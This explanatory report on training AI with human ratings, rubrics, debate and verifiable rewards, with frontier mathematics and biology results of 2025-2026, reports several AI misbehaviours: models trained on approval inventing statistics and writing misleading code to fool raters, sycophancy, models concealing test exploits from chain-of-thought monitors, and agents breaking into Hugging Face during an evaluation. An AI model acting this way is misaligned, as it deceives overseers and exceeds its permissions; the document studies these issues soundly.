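| Task and reward | Increase in answers people approved | Wrong judgements, before and after RL | Wrong answers people accepted, before and after RL |
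|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers hardly changed. In the first case, people judging the trained model did worse than chance. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs, so lack of effort doesn't explain the errors.

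The first model had learned to invent statistics and quotations that sounded relevant, and to argue for a wrong answer without contradicting itself. The programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so people relied on their own three to five tests. Its wrong programs could pass all of them, although the model had never seen them. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less, so the problem was the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

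Silver and Sutton worry about ideas too good for raters to recognise, but these models stopped improving well before their answers became too good for a careful person to judge. The test was hard for the raters, though, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, and few people can read that much in three minutes. People with more time would have caught more mistakes, and the models were small by current standards. Still, the time limit was not unrealistic, because developers collect many ratings from people who spend only a minute or so on each.

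### Who the raters are

The 169,352 comparisons in HH-RLHF came from only 115 people. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and recorded who gave each rating. Each person held about six conversations, many on subjects such as religion, abortion or the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Up to four of the study's 21 language models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the person rated each answer on a sliding scale.

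Almost everyone agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful. They disagreed widely on whether it should share their values, with answers spread around the middle of the scale. Model rankings also depended on who was rating. One model ranked seven places lower among people in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among people in Africa. Even the model that did best with a representative group of Americans was their first choice only 45% of the time when shown beside three others.

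People who talk about different things might rate models differently for that reason alone. Kirk and colleagues therefore compared people who had asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, and found that they still preferred different answers. But the participants all spoke English and worked on a paid research site, and as a group they were whiter, more Western and more educated than the world's population.

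Better recruitment of raters doesn't help if the answers they compare are all much the same. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people want an answer that draws on their faith and others want a secular one. If the model writes four secular answers, no rater can record a preference for a religious one.

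In a survey, 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose among answers to each request that were written to express different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Then 21 language models answered the same requests. People in every country held a wide range of preferences, but the models' English answers almost all expressed secular and individualist values, and covered only 41% of the human preference scores. A typical set of four answers from one model had about a 15% chance of including at least one that expressed traditional values.

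Asking a model to write four answers that represent diverse values raised that chance to about 60%. In a follow-up experiment, training on such varied answers let models learn any of the four value types tested, while training on ordinary answers barely changed the models. Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, the dataset in which raters showed almost no preference for agreement. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, and about two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 of the requests, at least ten people compared the same answers, which shows how much they disagree.

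### What an average hides

A standard reward model discards such disagreement because it gives each answer a single score. Suppose 70% of raters always prefer the secular answer to the grieving user and 30% always prefer the religious one. The learned gap between the two scores is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. The gap would be the same if every rater were undecided and chose the secular answer 70% of the time. A model that always gives the secular answer suits everyone fairly well if they are all undecided, but if they are split, it always gives 30% of users the answer they don't want.

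Averaging people's ratings can also favour the larger group. If one model earns 80 points from a majority of 80% and 40 from everyone else, its average is 72. A second model that earns 70 from everybody averages 70, so the first one wins, although the majority rates it only 10 points higher than the second and the minority rates it 30 points lower. In PRISM, when Kirk and colleagues let 100 white Americans choose the model instead of 100 representative Americans, the average rating across the whole population tended to rise, but people who were not white were worse off.

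One remedy is to adapt the answers to each user by giving the model information about them. This information can help the model respect the user's values, but it can also help it produce answers the user would like to hear. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with and without a profile of the user placed just before the question, and found that the profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

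### Written principles and rubrics

Developers can reduce their dependence on raters by writing down what they want and having an AI model apply it. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced one such method, Constitutional AI. A model answers a request, criticises its answer against a written principle, and revises it. Developers fine-tune the model on the revised answers. The model then compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and the developers train a reward model on those comparisons. The reward model for Claude 2 combined people's judgments of which answers were helpful with an AI model's judgments of which were harmless.

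Under this method, people still write the principles, and the judge interprets them using what it learned from human text. Written principles may differ from what people reward. Before their conversations, participants in PRISM stated how important various qualities were to them, but these statements correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing an answer. The difference can be an advantage, because someone who wants honest criticism may still press thumbs-down when they get it, and a written principle preserves what they wanted on reflection.

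A rubric is more specific, because it lists what a good answer to one question should contain. In 2025 OpenAI published HealthBench, for which 262 doctors helped write 5,000 conversations about health and more than 48,000 criteria for grading the replies. A criterion might award points for telling a user with chest pain to call an ambulance. An AI judge decides which criteria a reply meets and adds up the points, and developers can use such a total as a reward. The experts supply their knowledge once instead of reading every answer, but a reply can't earn points for a good idea they didn't think of.

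Rubrics can reintroduce a fault of human raters, the tendency to reward agreement, even when the judge is an AI and nobody has asked for flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues started from 3,602 values that AI assistants express in conversation and picked 20 that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour agreement, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher with the rubrics that emphasised the values. The effect is modest, and values chosen at random moved inappropriate agreement in both directions.

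### Help for the people who judge

Developers can give raters AI assistance instead of replacing them. OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out mistakes in code, and reported in 2024 that people working with it found more bugs than people working alone and flagged fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did by itself. In this arrangement, people make the final decision about which criticisms are sound.

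In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The method relies on lies being easier to expose than to defend. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested it in 2024 with questions from the same collection of reading passages as Wen and colleagues. The debaters could see the passage, but the judges could see only quotations the debaters chose. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. The judges became more accurate when the debaters were made more persuasive by selecting the most convincing of several draft arguments. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, persuasion made people less accurate, probably because there was no opponent to point out false claims.

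Later evidence is more mixed. In a 2025 study by Salman Rahman and colleagues, people judged disputed claims about subjects such as COVID-19 up to about 10% more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser. Also in 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how well weaker AI models could oversee stronger ones in several games. When the models were 400 Elo points apart, they expected oversight to succeed about 52% of the time in debates, but only 10% when the overseer had to find a flaw deliberately hidden in code.

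In all these experiments, somebody already knew the right answer and could use it to score the judges. The experiments show that people can, with help, judge material they haven't read or don't understand well. They are weaker evidence that help would be enough for work no expert can check, such as a new scientific theory, where both debaters might be wrong or the decisive objection might take a week to follow.

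### Judging an action or reporting its consequences

Principles, rubrics and debates can improve a judgement, but the judge still decides before anyone has acted on the answer. Silver and Sutton would rather reward an assistant for the consequences of its answer, such as how a cake tastes to the person who baked it, how tired people feel after a workout, or how much a headache still hurts.

Headaches illustrate the advantage. Suppose a doctor knows that one tablet helps 60% of patients and another helps 45%. If the doctor rated an assistant's advice before the patient tried it, they would reward it for recommending the first tablet. But a patient who tries each tablet for ten headaches might report relief three times with the first and eight times with the second. The doctor can't know this beforehand, and the patient can report it without medical training. The result arrives within hours,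 the patient can repeat the trial, and a wrong guess does little harm.

An assistant's advice on climate policy is hard to judge by its measured results. Silver and Sutton suggest rewarding an agent that fights global warming according to measured carbon dioxide levels. But a project that keeps a million tonnes of the gas out of the air lowers its concentration by only about 0.0001 parts per million. Natural events such as El Niño can change the yearly rise by thousands of times as much, so the measurement would be almost useless for judging whether the project worked. Someone would have to estimate its effect with a model or judge the plan on its merits. The agent could instead be rewarded based on emissions at a single factory, which an instrument can measure, but it would then gain from moving production to an unmonitored factory.

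The failed GPT-4o update doesn't fit neatly into the distinction between human judgment in advance and signals from the world. Silver and Sutton count likes among the signals from the world, and a thumbs-up in ChatGPT is a like from the person who received the answer. It records a real consequence of the answer, the user's immediate pleasure, but misses later ones. Someone whom the model encourages to quit a job may give a thumbs-up that evening and regret the decision six months later, and the rating won't reflect that regret. OpenAI's expert testers, who judged the update before its release, gave a better warning than the users did.

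A reward based on consequences can also only be given after those consequences happen. That is acceptable if an assistant recommends a headache tablet that doesn't work. But if it proposes a dose that might kill the patient, somebody has to judge the dose before the patient takes it.

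## What the frontier systems of 2025 and 2026 show

The most capable AI systems learn from human text, worked examples, ratings and RL on a very large scale. Their record can show that something is possible. For example, if one of them proves a theorem that nobody had proved, starting from human text didn't prevent it. The record is much weaker evidence about causes, because developers disclose little about their training data and haven't published comparisons of frontier systems that differ in only one ingredient. When a new model does better than the last, the reason may be more text, more RL, more computation while it answers, or some mixture.

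An equally capable system trained without human text would make a better comparison, but one prominent attempt to build one is still at an early stage. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, had no product in June 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*).

### Problems nobody had solved

Most mathematics tests for AI use problems whose authors already know the answers, so a high score shows that a model can do what some experts can. Open problems, if they really are open, test more directly whether a model can go beyond what human experts can do. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), an OpenAI executive claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website listing Erdős's problems, replied that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known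 about. The literature search was useful, but it retrieved knowledge that was already in human text.

A stronger case came in May 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's conjectures. Erdős had proposed that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points on a plane grows only slightly faster than n. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, for example, while four points forming two equilateral triangles with a shared unit side give five. According to Quanta Magazine, the model's argument drew on a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and related techniques solved other important problems within days. People had developed that branch of mathematics, so the discovery was a new use of existing human knowledge.

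Announcements like this don't show how often a model fails, so *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses a fixed test of 68 conjectures, which Bloom selected from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must write a complete proof or disproof in Lean. It has no internet access but can consult 476,000 papers in pure mathematics. The checker accepts a proof only if it establishes exactly the statement the researchers supplied, so a model can't earn credit by substituting an easier one.

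Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved none. The two solutions cost $218 and $247.

Astra solved three more problems in further attempts with larger budgets and varied settings. Every solution to those three cost more than $300, so the first run's smaller budget alone could explain why it missed them. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved.

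Requiring Lean probably lowers the scores. The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but its Lean version has 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the paper could cite.

Astra couldn't have memorised these solutions, because no proof of any of the 68 conjectures was known in August 2026, and no model Epoch had tested by late October had a published knowledge cutoff later than June. So a system that starts from human text can find proofs that no human text contains, at least in mathematics. Silver and Sutton could accept this, since they object to human data in isolation and frontier developers also use a great deal of RL. The results don't show whether RL taught Astra new methods or only made it more reliable, because outsiders can't compare it with its base model the way Yue and colleagues did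 with smaller models.

By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's tracking page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### The state of checking on 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, most of them the work of a model it had not released. It withdrew three the next day because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript's construction, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

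Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's manuscripts have a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results without a Lean proof. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and accepts that some unformalised results may be wrong.

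Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the statement matches the original question. Suppose the question asks for a positive whole number with some rare property, but the formal version doesn't exclude zero. If zero has the property, Lean will accept a one-line proof that doesn't answer the original question. For this reason, Bloom reviewed the AI-formalised statements in the Erdős test.

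The model attempted about 4,000 open problems with simple prompts, according to the critical blog post *Slopocalypse*. If so, the reported progress covers about 9% of them. That isn't comparable with Astra's 3% on Bloom's list, because OpenAI's figure includes partial solutions and its problems weren't selected for difficulty in the same way. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the failures too. They might show which kinds of mathematics the model is weak at, just as AlphaProof's two unsolved Olympiad problems showed a weakness in combinatorics.

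Some mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself, because several were very specific or went against what experts believed. *Scientific American* asked OpenAI about this, and the company didn't reply. A model that chose its own questions well would be significant, because Hubert and colleagues had written that research requires choosing interesting questions and that AlphaProof did not do this.

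The manuscripts also vary in how much a reader can learn from them. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found that one of his favourite problems had been solved but couldn't understand the paper. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that such a paper isn't yet part of mathematical knowledge. In their view, people come to believe a theorem by reading it, criticising it, generalising it and absorbing it into their work, and human attention limits how fast they can do this.

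This describes well how mathematicians come to rely on a result, but it is no reason to doubt that the result is true. A correct proof that nobody understands still refutes the claim that human data limits what a system can prove. Such a proof is much less useful to people, who read proofs largely for the methods. A later model trained on such proofs would also miss the explanations that human authors usually include.

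### Where the ideas came from

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can predict infinite speeds. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*. That is about 2% as much text as was used to pretrain Olmo 3. OpenAI said a customer would have paid about $15 million for a similar effort.

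*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (NPR, 2026) reports that mathematicians believed the AI's 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned little from it. People had also been close to a solution. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge were working on the same problem and alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this.

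Mathematicians working on closely related results had used OpenAI's tools for months, including on unpublished drafts. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not looked at those mathematicians' private data. But as Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, the company's first account didn't rule out that de-identified data from the mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models. Nobody has shown that the drafts influenced the proof, and outsiders can't settle the question without records of the training data.

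A similar dispute arose in biology the same month. Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours and found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They picked 20 for a closer look, and one agent noticed a row of short, repeating stretches of DNA beside one of these genes. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Anthropic hasn't yet established what the new system does.

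Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. He had shared drafts of his dissertation and an unpublished paper with Claude, along with an analysis of the experimental data that Anthropic's agents later used, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic replied that Claude had not been trained on users' conversations, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

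Mestre later said he couldn't show that Anthropic had taken his work. In Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says it is more plausible that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the announcement suggested. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases to start from, and four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists, according to Ilya Finkelstein, who works in the same field. Anthropic also accepts that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claims only the pattern beside it as new. A company Mestre had advised filed a patent in 2023 covering the enzymes he had found, so some relevant information may have been public.

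Anthropic could clear up part of this by publishing the exact prompts, which its report left out. Repeating the search with a model trained before Mestre first used Claude would test his original worry directly, but a model that old might be too weak to find anything.

The enzyme is weaker evidence than the Erdős problems in the argument about human data. Mathematicians knew those problems were open, and a program checked the answers, but at least one group says it had already made the enzyme finding. Even by Anthropic's account, the agents found a pattern in DNA that people had collected and sequenced, and human scientists carried out the laboratory experiments.

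### Whether people can still read the reasoning

A verifiable reward does not train a model to make its reasoning readable to people, as R1-Zero showed when it mixed languages in its reasoning. For 3x + 7 = 22, a checker would score "15, so 5", or even a private notation, as highly as a full explanation.

In 2025, researchers from several laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The paper, by Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues, argues that a readable chain of thought gives people a chance to notice that a model intends to do something harmful before it acts. It gives two reasons to expect the chain of thought to contain useful information. On hard tasks, current models have to write down intermediate results because they can't do all the work internally. Models also tend to reason openly on easier tasks because they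 learned from human language.

Korbak and colleagues call this opportunity fragile. The more training consists of RL that rewards only results, the further a model may drift from the language it learned in pretraining. Developers could also spoil the chain of thought by rewarding reasoning that looks good, or by building models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words, which is close to what Silver and Sutton recommend.

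A readable chain of thought can leave out information that influenced the model's answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. More RL on checkable tasks at first made Claude mention the hints more often, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

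These hints were simple enough for a model to use without writing anything down. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggled to hide their reasoning from a monitor when the task was too hard to do without writing that reasoning out. The chain of thought may therefore be most reliable for detecting complicated plans, which would also be the most dangerous, and least reliable for detecting small biases such as flattery.

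Experiments at OpenAI give mixed evidence on how training affects the usefulness of chains of thought for monitoring. Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025) found that a weaker model caught a stronger one exploiting its tests much more often when it could read the stronger model's chain of thought as well as its actions. When they penalised the stronger model for thinking about exploits, it learned to keep exploiting the tests without mentioning its intention. But in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Melody Guan and colleagues found that RL at the scale developers were then using did not materially reduce how much a monitor could learn from the reasoning. Longer chains of thought were generally more informative than shorter ones.

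Large amounts of RL had therefore not made models' reasoning uninformative by the end of 2025. However, OpenAI was studying its own models, and later systems have had more training. Outsiders usually see only a summary of a frontier model's reasoning, so they depend on developers to notice and report if it becomes less informative.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, used such records to study a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. It concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how they were being scored. This fits the worry that RL teaches models to pursue scores, but nobody has established which part of the agents' training caused the behaviour.

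### What developers pay people for

Developers were buying a lot of human data in 2025, which they presumably would not have done if it no longer helped frontier systems. That year, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that organises human labelling, though the deal also brought Scale's chief executive to Meta. Surge AI, a competitor, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024, according to Reuters.

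The work has also become more specialised. Mercor, which recruits professionals to train and test models, said in October 2025 that it paid its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. That would pay for about 2,200 people working eight hours a day, compared with the 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT. Bloomberg reported in the same month that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build the kind of financial models that junior bankers produce.

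Developers also buy RL environments, such as a copy of an online shop where an agent practises placing orders and a program checks whether the right goods are in the basket. TechCrunch, citing The Information, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. The figure comes from unnamed sources.

These purchases suggest that developers in 2025 still depended on people for goals and checks, even as models generated more of their own practice. Somebody still has to decide what the bankers' spreadsheet should contain, or which goods belong in the basket. The purchases don't show that human data makes up a growing share of training, because a model can attempt the same task thousands of times and turn a little expert work into a great deal of machine-written text. Developers who spend more on environments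 and less on worked answers are also moving toward Silver and Sutton's proposal that systems learn from environments.
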